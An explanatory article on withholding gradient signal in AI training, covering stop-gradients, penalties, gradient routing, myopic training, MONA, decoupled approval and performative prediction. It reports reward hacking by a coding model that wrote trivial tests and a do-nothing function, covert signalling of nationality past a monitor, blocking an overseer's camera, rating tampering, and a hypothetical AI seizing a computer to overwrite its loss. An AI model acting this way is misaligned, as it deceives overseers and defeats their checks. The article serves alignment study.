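# Withholding gradient signal on purpose as a tool of AI alignment

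## How a training signal reaches a model and where it can be blocked

Withholding gradient signal means deliberately keeping part of the training signal from changing a model. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, are interested in techniques for doing this because training can instil unwanted goals and skills. They reason that a model is less likely to learn an unwanted behaviour if that behaviour never leads to an update. Engineers routinely use the same operations for purposes unrelated to safety, and much of what can go wrong with them appears even in a model with a single parameter.

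### From a loss to an update

A neural network is a large formula whose parameters are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large language model. To train the network, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is on some examples, and then adjust the parameters to reduce it. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. If a slope is positive, raising that parameter would raise the loss, so the optimizer (the routine that applies the updates) lowers the parameter. The negative of the gradient gives the direction and size of the change in each parameter that would most reduce the loss.

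Backpropagation computes all of these slopes in one backward pass. It starts at the loss and works back layer by layer, multiplying local slopes together by the chain rule. A parameter receives a slope only if an unbroken path of operations connects it to the loss, so cutting a path blocks the signal that would have travelled along it.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further on example answers. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a person, a program or another model scores them. The score, or reward, is a number, and it often comes from something that has no gradient, such as a test that a piece of code passes or fails.

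The policy gradient gets around that difficulty. "Policy" here means the model's probabilities over possible actions, which for a language model are tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the result in a few lines:

gradient of the expected reward = average over sampled answers of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the answer)

Policy gradient methods rely on the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which turns the gradient of the average score into an average that developers can estimate by sampling answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in the simplest version, a good score raises the probability of every token in the answer, including tokens that contributed nothing to the score.

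This calculation does not differentiate the reward. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) proves that developers can write it as an ordinary loss, log-probability times sampled cost, and backpropagate through that loss to get an unbiased gradient estimate. *DiCE* (2018) describes the sampled costs in that loss as fixed numbers that do not depend on the parameters. The model still learns to earn the reward, because the reward multiplies the update. Blocking derivatives through the reward function would therefore have no effect, and anyone who wants to remove an incentive from reinforcement learning has to keep the reward value itself out of that multiplication.

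Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend, as when a coding model edits the tests instead of fixing the program. A monitor is any detector of unwanted behaviour. It can be a rule, a language model that reads transcripts, or a probe, which is a small classifier that works from the model's internal activations. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that many current models write before the answer. Ablation means setting a part of the network to zero, or deleting it, to remove what that part learned.

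### The stop-gradient operation

The basic tool for breaking a chain is the stop-gradient, written here as sg. It passes a value forward unchanged, so sg(f) = f, but backpropagation treats that value as a constant, so the gradient of sg(f) is 0. The main programming libraries all provide it. PyTorch's version is *torch.Tensor.detach*, and TensorFlow's documentation recommends its version when a programmer needs to "pretend that the value was a constant".

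At x = 3, the function x² has a value of 9 and a gradient of 2x = 6. Since x² is x times x, each copy of x contributes 3 to that gradient. Putting a stop-gradient on one copy gives x · sg(x). The value is still 9, but the gradient is 3 because only the other copy contributes. With both copies stopped, the value is still 9 and the gradient is 0. The JAX library uses this last case as its worked example.

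Minimising x · sg(x), where sg is the stop-gradient operator, blocks half of the gradient of x² but leaves the incentive to drive x to zero fully intact. The optimizer takes steps half as long in the same direction.

The effect of a stop-gradient is harder to predict in larger models. Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, define the operation by tagging each occurrence of the model in the loss as stopped or unstopped and differentiating only the unstopped ones. The result, known as a "semi-gradient", is generally not the gradient of the original loss. It may not be the gradient of any loss, in which case training can circle indefinitely. The loss value does not show this. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on scoring the steps of a model's reasoning, the stop-gradient changes the update but not the prediction, the loss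 or the set of best solutions. The paper's proofs describe the best solution but do not guarantee that training reaches it.

One routine use is in value learning, where a network estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The training target for that estimate is the reward just received plus the network's own discounted estimate for the next situation:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of action a′ in the next situation s′. The prediction and the target both depend on the network, so if gradients flowed through both, the optimizer could close the gap by moving the target towards the prediction. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tells programmers to treat the target as a fixed label and warns that letting gradients through it changes the algorithm and can destabilise it.

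The other standard example comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained a network to give matching outputs for two altered views of the same picture. A network can meet that objective perfectly but learn nothing useful by giving the same output for every picture. With a stop-gradient on one of the two branches, a simple classifier on top of the learned features reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Without the stop-gradient, the network collapsed to a constant output and accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) proved that, under a technical condition, removing the stop-gradient shrinks the weights of a simple linear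 network to zero.

Another of Chen and He's experiments bears more directly on alignment. Their network had a small extra module, the predictor, on the branch without the stop-gradient, and their symmetric loss used each view in turn as the fixed target. When they removed the predictor, training collapsed even with every stop-gradient in place. As with x · sg(x), the total update halved in size but kept its direction, because the gradient blocked in one term of the loss came back through the other. The network therefore learned what it would have learned without the stop-gradients.

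### Four places to block a signal

A stop-gradient can block one path by which a network influences its loss. A common example is value learning, where the network affects the loss through both its prediction and the target, and the stop-gradient blocks only the path through the target. Alignment researchers often worry about paths that run outside the network, through a user who reacts to an output or an environment that the model has altered. A stop-gradient cannot block these paths. If the altered environment raises the reward, the policy gradient will reinforce the action that altered it, even though no derivative passed through the environment. Blocking such a path requires changing which rewards count towards which actions.

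Developers can block the training signal from some of the data. When they fine-tune a chatbot, they usually exclude the user's prompt from the loss, so that the model learns to write responses and not to predict queries. The model still reads the prompt. For reinforcement learning, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly advises developers to leave prompts, padding and the output of external tools out of the probabilities that training adjusts, since the model did not write them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, also sets the gradient from a well-rewarded action to zero once training has raised that action's probability by a set margin, and keeps it there until the next round of samples.

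Developers can block the training signal from some of a model's parameters, commonly by freezing a pretrained network and training only a small new module attached to it. The method of freezing matters because software may treat a gradient of zero differently from a missing one. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, optimizers take a step when the gradient is zero and skip the parameter when there is none. A respondent in the forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?* showed the effect with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. After one update with a large gradient, the respondent set the gradient to zero and took another step, and the weight still moved from −2.61 to −3.19. When the gradient was removed altogether, the weight didn't change. A mask that multiplies gradients by zero can therefore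 let earlier gradients keep changing the weights for a while.

Developers keep a held-out evaluation suite, a set of test questions whose scores never enter the loss, to find out whether a model has learned something general. The scores stay informative because the model isn't trained to raise them. The separation is rarely perfect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how teams often train with several learning rates and keep the saved version that does best on the held-out suite. No gradient flows from the suite, but developers still use its scores to choose the final model. Choosing among five candidates exerts far less pressure toward high scores than thousands of gradient steps would, though the pressure grows with the number of candidates.

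### No push, a penalty and a redirected push

"Not rewarding" a behaviour can mean giving it no gradient, a negative gradient or a redirected gradient, and the finished models differ in each case. With no gradient, the example contributes nothing to the update. A negative gradient penalises the behaviour, making it less likely. A redirected gradient is applied at full strength, but the redirection changes which parameters it updates.

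Developers can easily apply a penalty while believing they have only withheld a reward. Most policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from the reward, typically the average score of other answers to the same prompt, to make the gradient estimates less noisy. Suppose a model writes four answers, one earning 1 and the others 0. In the leave-one-out version, the baseline for each answer is the mean of the other three. The successful answer gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, while each of the others gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, so their reward of zero acts as a penalty. To keep those answers from contributing to the gradient, the developer must mask them out of the loss.

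In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training language models on 7,500 mathematics problems. One method updated the model only on correct answers, so wrong answers produced no gradient. The other updated it only on wrong answers, which it penalised. They then measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on correct answers improved its first attempt, but with more than eight attempts it did worse than before training, because its answers had lost much of their variety. Training it only on wrong answers improved its results at every k up to 256. Qwen3-4B, when trained only on wrong answers, solved 94.0% of test problems on the first attempt, level with a standard algorithm that used both kinds of answer, while training only on correct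 answers brought no improvement.

Their analysis of the gradient explains the difference. A model's token probabilities must sum to one, so reinforcing one token lowers the probability of every other, including good alternatives. Penalising a token shifts probability to the others in proportion to how likely they already were. This helped in these experiments because the models could already produce plausible correct steps. It would be less helpful if a developer penalised an unwanted behaviour and the next most likely behaviour was a subtler version of it.

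Penalties have other side effects. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes the usual penalty objective as unbounded below, with no target at which learning would be complete. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, identifies a "squeezing effect", in which badly applied penalties move probability from the penalised answer to whatever the model currently favours. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports experiments in which penalising wrong answers to mathematics problems sometimes lowered the probability of correct answers or barely raised it, especially where the wrong answers were partly right.

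Redirection is the newest of these treatments. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) masks gradients according to the data, so that chosen examples update only chosen parameters. The model still learns the unwanted skill, but the developer hopes to remove it later by ablating those parameters.

### Why a behaviour with no gradient still changes

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, w, and two outputs, A = w and B = 0.5w. At the start w = 0, so both outputs are 0. The developer wants A to equal 1 and trains with a step size of 1 on a loss that is half the squared error in A and does not include B.

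The loss is ½(w − 1)², and its gradient at w = 0 is −1. One step against the gradient moves w from 0 to 1. Output A is now 1, as intended, but output B has also moved from 0 to 0.5, even though no training example concerned it.

Ren gives the general rule. To a first approximation, the change in an untrained output is minus the step size, times the similarity between the two examples, times the error on the trained one. The similarity is the product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the parameters, summed over all the parameters they share. In the toy model, the similarity is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the error is 0 − 1 = −1, so the predicted change in B is 0.5, which is exact because the model is linear. If B had instead depended on a parameter of its own, the similarity would have been zero and B would have stayed at 0. For language models, the rule needs another factor because probabilities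 must sum to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses that version to study over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

The same toy model illustrates the drawbacks of the alternatives. If the developer adds B's value to the loss as a penalty to discourage B, the gradient at w = 0 becomes −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and one step takes w to 0.5. Training stops there, with A at 0.5 and B at 0.25, each half its value without the penalty. If the developer drops A from the loss and trains on the penalty alone, w falls by 0.5 at every step and never settles. Redirection replaces w with w + v in both outputs, starts v at 0, and lets training on A update only v. After one step v is 1, A is 1 and B is 0.5, the same outputs as ordinary training on A, but deleting v returns both to 0. This is useful when A is the skill the developer wants to remove.

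Real networks use many of the same parameters for different inputs. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, using only five of the ten digits. The compressed code it learned also allowed accurate reconstruction of the other five, which it had never seen in training. Shared parameters also affect value learning. The stop-gradient blocks the gradient through the target, but *Distributed Deep Q-Learning* (2015) notes that an update which raises the estimate for one situation often raises the estimate for the next one too, and with it the target. Engineers therefore usually add a second block by computing targets from a lagged copy of the network, which stays fixed for a number of steps. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such copies as a core component of most popular reinforcement-learning algorithms.

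For an alignment researcher, leaving a route open can have worse consequences than an unstable estimate. A model that gets no direct gradient towards an unwanted goal may still acquire the goal from related examples that do produce a gradient. Keeping a monitor out of the reward removes the training pressure to fool it, but the model may still have a strong incentive to do what the monitor was built to catch. The question for each technique is therefore whether withholding the signal prevents the model from acquiring the unwanted incentive or only hides the incentive from the people looking for it.

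## Myopic training: no credit for later effects

Myopic training gives a model's output no credit for effects beyond a set horizon, such as the current step or episode. Suppose an assistant flatters a user today, and the user therefore rates it more generously tomorrow. Reinforcement learning over both days would reinforce the flattery using both ratings, while training with a one-day horizon would ignore tomorrow's. Some alignment researchers hope this will produce systems that don't aim to reshape their users, their data or their own future rewards.

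Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The simplest myopic version keeps only r₁. Setting the discount factor γ to zero has the same effect, but any value above zero still gives later rewards some weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.005, so a reward of 1,000 at that distance adds about 5 to the credit for the current action. A fixed horizon shorter than 50 steps gives that reward a weight of zero. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a version with an adjustable horizon, which counts nearby rewards in full and ignores the rest. They warn that horizons longer than one step let later rewards regain some influence. If each action gets credit for the next step's reward as well as its own, the reward at step 3 shapes the action at step 2, which in turn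 affects the credit for the action at step 1.

Myopic training is a procedure, and it may or may not produce a myopic model, meaning one that does not choose its outputs for their later effects. A model trained one step at a time could still carry out long plans, and a model with long-term goals could give short-sighted answers throughout its training.

### Two channels of influence

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), an essay on an online alignment forum, explains how training can ignore one of the ways a model affects its own loss. A model's parameters affect its total loss through the quality of each prediction and through the effect of its answers on the data it will meet later. Training sends gradient only through the first channel, as if a stop-gradient were applied to the second.

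Demski finds the same structure in the Nash equilibrium. A player's strategy affects their payoff both through the moves it produces and through the reactions of opponents who know it. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best response to the opponents' existing behaviour, ignoring how a different strategy would have changed that behaviour. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver with a reputation for going straight would win more often, but learning from one round at a time gives no credit for building that reputation.

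A model with one parameter, m, shows the effect. Let m, between 0 and 1, be how much the model's first answer alters the next example. Altering the next example makes the first answer less accurate, so the first loss is ½m². It also makes the next example easier, so the second loss is 1 − M, where M is the value m had when the model gave its first answer. By then M is part of the data, so no gradient flows through it. The total loss is lowest at m = 1, where it is ½, compared with 1 at m = 0. Training still drives m to 0, because the only gradient on m comes from the first loss.

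In a large network, the later example does produce a gradient. Demski argues that this gradient strengthens the parameters that took advantage of the easy example, which may not be the ones that made it easy. A pattern of parameters that manipulates the data loses accuracy on the first example. Other patterns, which Demski compares to parasites, can exploit the result without losing accuracy. As they grow, they weaken the manipulating pattern until it can no longer manipulate the data.

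Rohin Shah, in a comment on the essay, traced the effect to a common assumption in machine learning, that data points are independent. Demski replied that it also occurs in Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis and does not rely on that assumption. A hypothesis there gains weight by predicting well, whether or not it influenced the data at the time, so free riders still gain more weight than manipulators. Reinforcement learning over many steps is different because it explicitly credits earlier actions for later rewards.

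### The safety argument and its premises

The case for myopic training as a safety measure has three steps:

1. The gradient gives no credit for later effects.
2. Training therefore does not select for pursuing them.
3. The trained model therefore does not pursue them.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for these steps. An incentive is "present" if the behaviour would improve performance. It is "revealed" if the learning algorithm would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if not. It is "pursued" if the model behaves that way. "Hidden" means hidden from the learner, not from the people inspecting it. Myopic training leaves the incentive present in the environment and is meant to keep it hidden, so its success depends on details of the training process that developers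 may change for other reasons.

### How selection restores the credit

Krueger and colleagues built small tests in which a learner could improve its results by changing its own future data. In one, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating averages 0 per step and always defecting averages −½, but a myopic learner should defect. Agents trained by policy gradient with a discount factor of zero almost always defected.

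The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies the copies' settings. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained with a discount factor of zero and the same reward function. The same effect appeared in a supervised test, where a model predicted two random numbers that averaged zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them reduced accuracy immediately but made the other constant at the next step. Models did not learn to do this under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training.

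In the one-parameter model, for example, a copy with m = 0 has a total loss of 1, and a copy with m = 0.1 has a total loss of 0.005 + 0.9 = 0.905. Gradient descent pushes m towards zero in any copy, but a developer who keeps whichever copy has the lower total loss will keep the manipulative copy. This outer loop, the process that chooses among training runs, therefore gives credit for later effects even though the gradient does not.

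The effect depends on which learners benefit from the manipulation. A commenter on *Partial Agency* argued that evolutionary algorithms tend to produce non-myopic models, then withdrew the argument. If the whole population meets the same data, models that sacrificed nothing to manipulate it benefit just as much as those that did. In the population-based experiments, however, each learner had its own copy of the environment and kept the benefit. Krueger and colleagues propose removing this advantage through context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy at each step, so that another learner inherits the benefit. Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the original level in most settings, but with ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

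Selection after a single step also produced cooperation, although it should be as short-sighted as the learners themselves. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between successive moves. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated one step ago, so it is already receiving the reward for that earlier move, and selection copies it. The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a form of value learning, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, its estimate for cooperating came largely from steps that followed cooperation. These failures needed a contrived starting point, without which Q-learning always defected, but they persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. A discount factor of zero therefore does not guarantee even that later effects earn no credit.

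Population-based training made a simulated news recommender more accurate, and it also made users' interests drift further and the user base shift more quickly towards a single type of user. These larger shifts occurred only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%; below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Context swapping did not help, probably because the simulated audiences grew apart and a recommender suited to one was wrong for the next. The simulation was designed so that recommendations would change users, so its results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in real services. But the mechanism requires only that a developer compare versions on a measure that includes later effects. For example, a company has such an outer loop if it trains each chatbot reply on its immediate rating, then keeps the version whose users return most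 often.

### When one structure causes the effect and profits from it

The parasite argument assumes that one part of the network causes the later effect and another exploits it. Demski acknowledges that the same part might do both. The one-parameter model can represent this with a second loss of k(1 − Mm), where M is the earlier manipulation, m is now also the model's skill at exploiting it, and k is the size of the prize. The first loss contributes m to the gradient on m, and the second contributes −kM. Since M equals m, the sum is (1 − k)m. If k is below 1, manipulation shrinks to zero. If k is above 1, any small accidental manipulation grows, even though no gradient passes through M.

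Demski thinks this is most likely with an inner optimizer, a part of the network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. It could plan the manipulation and then exploit it, while competing parts would have too little information about the plan to free-ride. Evan Hubinger, whose notion of myopia the essay takes up, added in the comments that models with unrestricted goals may also be simpler than those with restricted ones, so training might find them first. Demski agreed that this could happen in practice and limited the claim to what training would produce in the long run.

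Researchers can use ordinary language models to measure how much difference the missing gradient makes. A transformer, the usual design for these models, computes internal values (hidden states) at each token, and the computation at later tokens uses them. The loss on a later token therefore sends gradient back into the computation at earlier ones. This gradient rewards the model for storing information that will be useful later, but not for writing text that is easier to continue, since the training text is already fixed.

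Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models in which the computation at each token used earlier hidden states but sent no gradient back to them. They wanted to test whether models learn to compute features specifically for later tokens (pre-caching), or whether the features that help with the current token also happen to help with later ones (breadcrumbs).

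One experiment on pre-caching used a task that is very hard without it. At each position the model received a random number, and with probability p it had to output a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. Otherwise it had to repeat the current number. A two-layer model could solve the task by computing each sine when the number arrived and adding the sines up later. Ordinary training found this solution for every p tested, from 0.01 to 1, with normalised losses between 0.003 and 0.096. With the gradient blocked, losses were between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always output zero would have a loss of 1.26.

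On natural text, blocking the gradient mattered much less. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million short passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with the gradient blocked, and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier hidden states. Most of what GPT-2 gained from earlier tokens therefore came from breadcrumbs, features that helped with later tokens even though training gave them no credit for it. The blocked model was slightly better at the start of a passage, because all its computation could go toward predicting the next token. It fell behind later in the passage, because it had not stored information at earlier tokens specifically for later use.

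However, when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters with both methods, the gap in loss grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. Current models are far larger, so the GPT-2 figure is a poor guide to how much they prepare for later tokens.

The same paper proves that training with the gradient blocked settles on a myopic solution, in which each step is optimal given the past, if the loss meets certain conditions. One condition, forward bias, roughly requires that the model depend more on its parameters through the current computation than through past ones. In the one-parameter model, this condition fails once k reaches 1, the same point at which manipulation stops dying out. Real networks do not satisfy the theorem's other conditions, such as convexity, so the theorem does not rule out manipulation in them. It does show that whether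 training selects for later effects depends on the strength of a feedback loop as well as on where the gradient flows.

### Goals that training never rewarded

Even if training never selects for later effects, the trained model might pursue them because of how it generalises. Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in the comments on *Partial Agency*. Dai granted that gradient descent would not teach a model to manipulate future questions, but suggested that the model might manipulate the loss on the current one. Suppose its goal is a low number in the memory location where the computer stores the loss. On every training question, the easiest way to get a low number is to answer well, so training reinforces the model. A far more capable version might instead output a string that exploits a flaw in the surrounding software, take over the computer and overwrite the number. The attack happens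 within one step, so a shorter horizon would not prevent it.

Hubinger thought this was possible but would be very surprising, because in his view training tends to produce goals that are simple and easy to express in terms of a model's inputs. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain, which they can feel directly, rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which would require a detailed theory of the world. Caring about a memory location would be like caring about DNA. Dai answered that simple goals would score slightly worse on varied questions, so with enough training and computing power the model should end up with the more exact goal. Another commenter pointed out that where the training labels contain mistakes, matching the stored label gives a lower loss than giving the right answer.

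Myopic training does not settle the disagreement about whether training favours simple goals or goals that fit the loss exactly. A model that wants to give correct answers and a model that wants a low stored loss behave alike on correctly labelled questions until tampering becomes possible, so they receive the same gradients. Hubinger also noted that a model with long-term goals could behave myopically during training if it was being deceptive. Shah doubted that incentives for limited goals would remain effective once a model could reason, since a model trying to achieve something in the wider world could work out that later effects matter.

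No experiment supported either side of this exchange, but the exchange does show that a short time horizon is not enough for the safety argument. A model's goal can be limited to the present moment and still concern the state of the world at that moment. The argument would be stronger for a model whose goal concerned only its output, not anything the output causes, but blocking credit for later steps does not by itself produce that goal.

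### Foresight from an overseer

A purely myopic agent would be of little use for tasks that need many steps. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, deal with this by putting the foresight into the reward. Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). At each step the agent maximises the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

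r_MONA = r_immediate + r_approval

The overseer must score each action without seeing what it leads to. An agent can then learn a long plan if each step looks sensible to the overseer, but it gets no reward for a step whose benefit the overseer did not foresee. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get an undeserved reward.

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and was scored on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote code and was scored on the share of its own tests that the code passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the tests for the code's later score.

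After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times on an already sorted list, then a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a function that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the models with ordinary training got more reward, but the MONA models did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA model also tried multi-step hacks during training but did not learn them because nothing reinforced them. Oddly, the prompt included an instruction to be a bad programmer, because the model already solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

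In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, although the researchers had designed the task so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality. The monitor may have contributed little to the hidden signalling, since ordinary training still produced it when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. They also built an auction game to test for collusion, but left it out of their main results because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

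The researchers varied the agent's horizon in a small simulated world. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. It could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera more often, while agents with a one-step horizon and good approval scores learned the intended behaviour. MONA also trained cheating out of an agent that started with a policy of always cheating, which suggests that the method changes what training reinforces and not only whether the agent discovers the hack.

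The results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by passing each summary to a frozen copy of the model and checking the resulting decision. The hack returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. Using a better forecaster has a similar risk. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal in a summary, correctly forecast a high reward and so raise the summary's approval score.

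The paper's theoretical result has a similar scope. It proves that a MONA agent's training objective gives it an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent can still benefit from deceiving the overseer within a step, or from single-step hacks such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers. It may also find a long-term hack by chance if the first step happens to earn immediate reward. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for such hacks, though they say they cannot prove that MONA rules out any class of long-term hacks.

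### Decoupled approval

An action can also corrupt the feedback about itself. If an agent can press a button that raises every rating, even training with a one-step horizon will reinforce pressing it, provided the rating arrives after the press. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) separates the action that affects the world from the action that receives the feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Training then updates only the query's probability.

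Suppose an agent works half the time, which deserves a rating of 1, and presses the button the other half, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating is given. In ordinary training, working receives 1 and pressing receives 10, so the agent learns to press. With decoupling, the agent presses the button on half of all steps, whichever action the query is about, so pressing adds an average of 5 to the ratings for both actions. Queries about working then receive 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and queries about pressing receive 0 + 5 = 5. Working is rated 1 higher, the same margin as without tampering.

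The general proof takes one line. If tampering adds an amount c to the true rating δ, the expected update is

average of (δ × gradient of the log-probability of the query) + average of c × average of (gradient of the log-probability of the query)

The last average is zero because a policy's probabilities always sum to one, so tampering drops out. The c term splits into a product of averages only because the agent draws the two actions independently and c does not depend on the query. If the button added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, ratings would average 5 for queries about pressing and 1 for queries about working, and the agent would learn to press. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering make c depend on the query.

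In a simulated 3D world designed for studying tampering, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed the task well. The method's main attraction is that the supervisor in these experiments did not need to recognise tampering. However, the Q-learning version needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action, and without it the agent can still converge on tampering.

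### The price in performance

MONA will almost always get a lower measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it does not optimise total reward. It also misses good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent that depended on their approval would have been unlikely to learn it.

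The size of the loss depends on how well the overseer judges actions. MONA would provably find an optimal policy if the approval scores perfectly reflected each action's long-term value. It would do at least as well as an expert if the scores reflected the value of taking an action and then acting as the expert usually would. In the camera experiment, agents with noisy approval scores needed longer horizons to do the task reliably, and longer horizons brought back the risk of cheating. Decoupled approval also depends on the overseer, since its guarantees assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to judge an action's long-term consequences.

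In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring first, and considered MONA appropriate where developers could not tolerate even rare failures that a monitor might miss. Models have become much more capable since then, which strengthens the case for MONA but also makes the strategies it would forgo more valuable. Commercial pressure is another difficulty, because a developer who compared the two coding models by training reward would have kept the one that cheated on its tests. That choice would itself have been an outer loop selecting against myopia.

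## Predictions that change what they predict

A published forecast can change the event it describes. Researchers call such predictions performative. If a newspaper prints an AI system's estimate that a bank will probably suffer a run, some readers will withdraw their money and make the run more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, gives the example of a navigation system that congests a road by recommending it to everyone leaving a concert as the fastest way home.

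Some alignment researchers have proposed building "oracle" AIs, which would make forecasts without pursuing goals in the world. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy can be unsafe, even though it seems to reward only telling the truth, because a forecaster that influences events can become more accurate by making the world easier to predict as well as by predicting it better. Hudson (2024) gives the worst case in *Joint Scoring Rules*: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". These two ways of becoming more accurate are the two channels in Demski's essay, and forecasting is simple enough that we can calculate what happens when training blocks one of them.

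### How a false forecast can earn the best score

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. Squared error, (y − p)², is strictly proper. Here p is the forecast, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

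(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the inaccuracy of the forecast and the second is the unpredictability of the event. When q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the inaccuracy, which it does by reporting q.

Suppose that forecasting a bank run with probability p makes the true probability of a run q = 0.2 + 0.7p. A fixed point is a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it, so p = q. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.7p gives a single fixed point at p = 2/3.

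| Forecast p | True probability q | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the highest loss of the three. Over the whole range, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.3p − 0.4p², which is lowest at p = 1. A forecaster that optimises through both channels will therefore announce that a run is certain. That forecast is false, and it raises the chance of a run from 67% to 90%.

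A slightly dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one. Raising the forecast from the fixed point of 2/3 to 0.70 adds only 0.0001 of inaccuracy, but it moves the true probability to 0.69 and cuts the unpredictability from 0.222 to 0.214. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that forecasters usually have this incentive to move away from a fixed point. A slight change to the forecast there has almost no effect on inaccuracy, while its effect on unpredictability is usually larger. The two effects balance only in special cases, such as a forecast with no influence or, under squared error, a fixed point at exactly ½. If the influence varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

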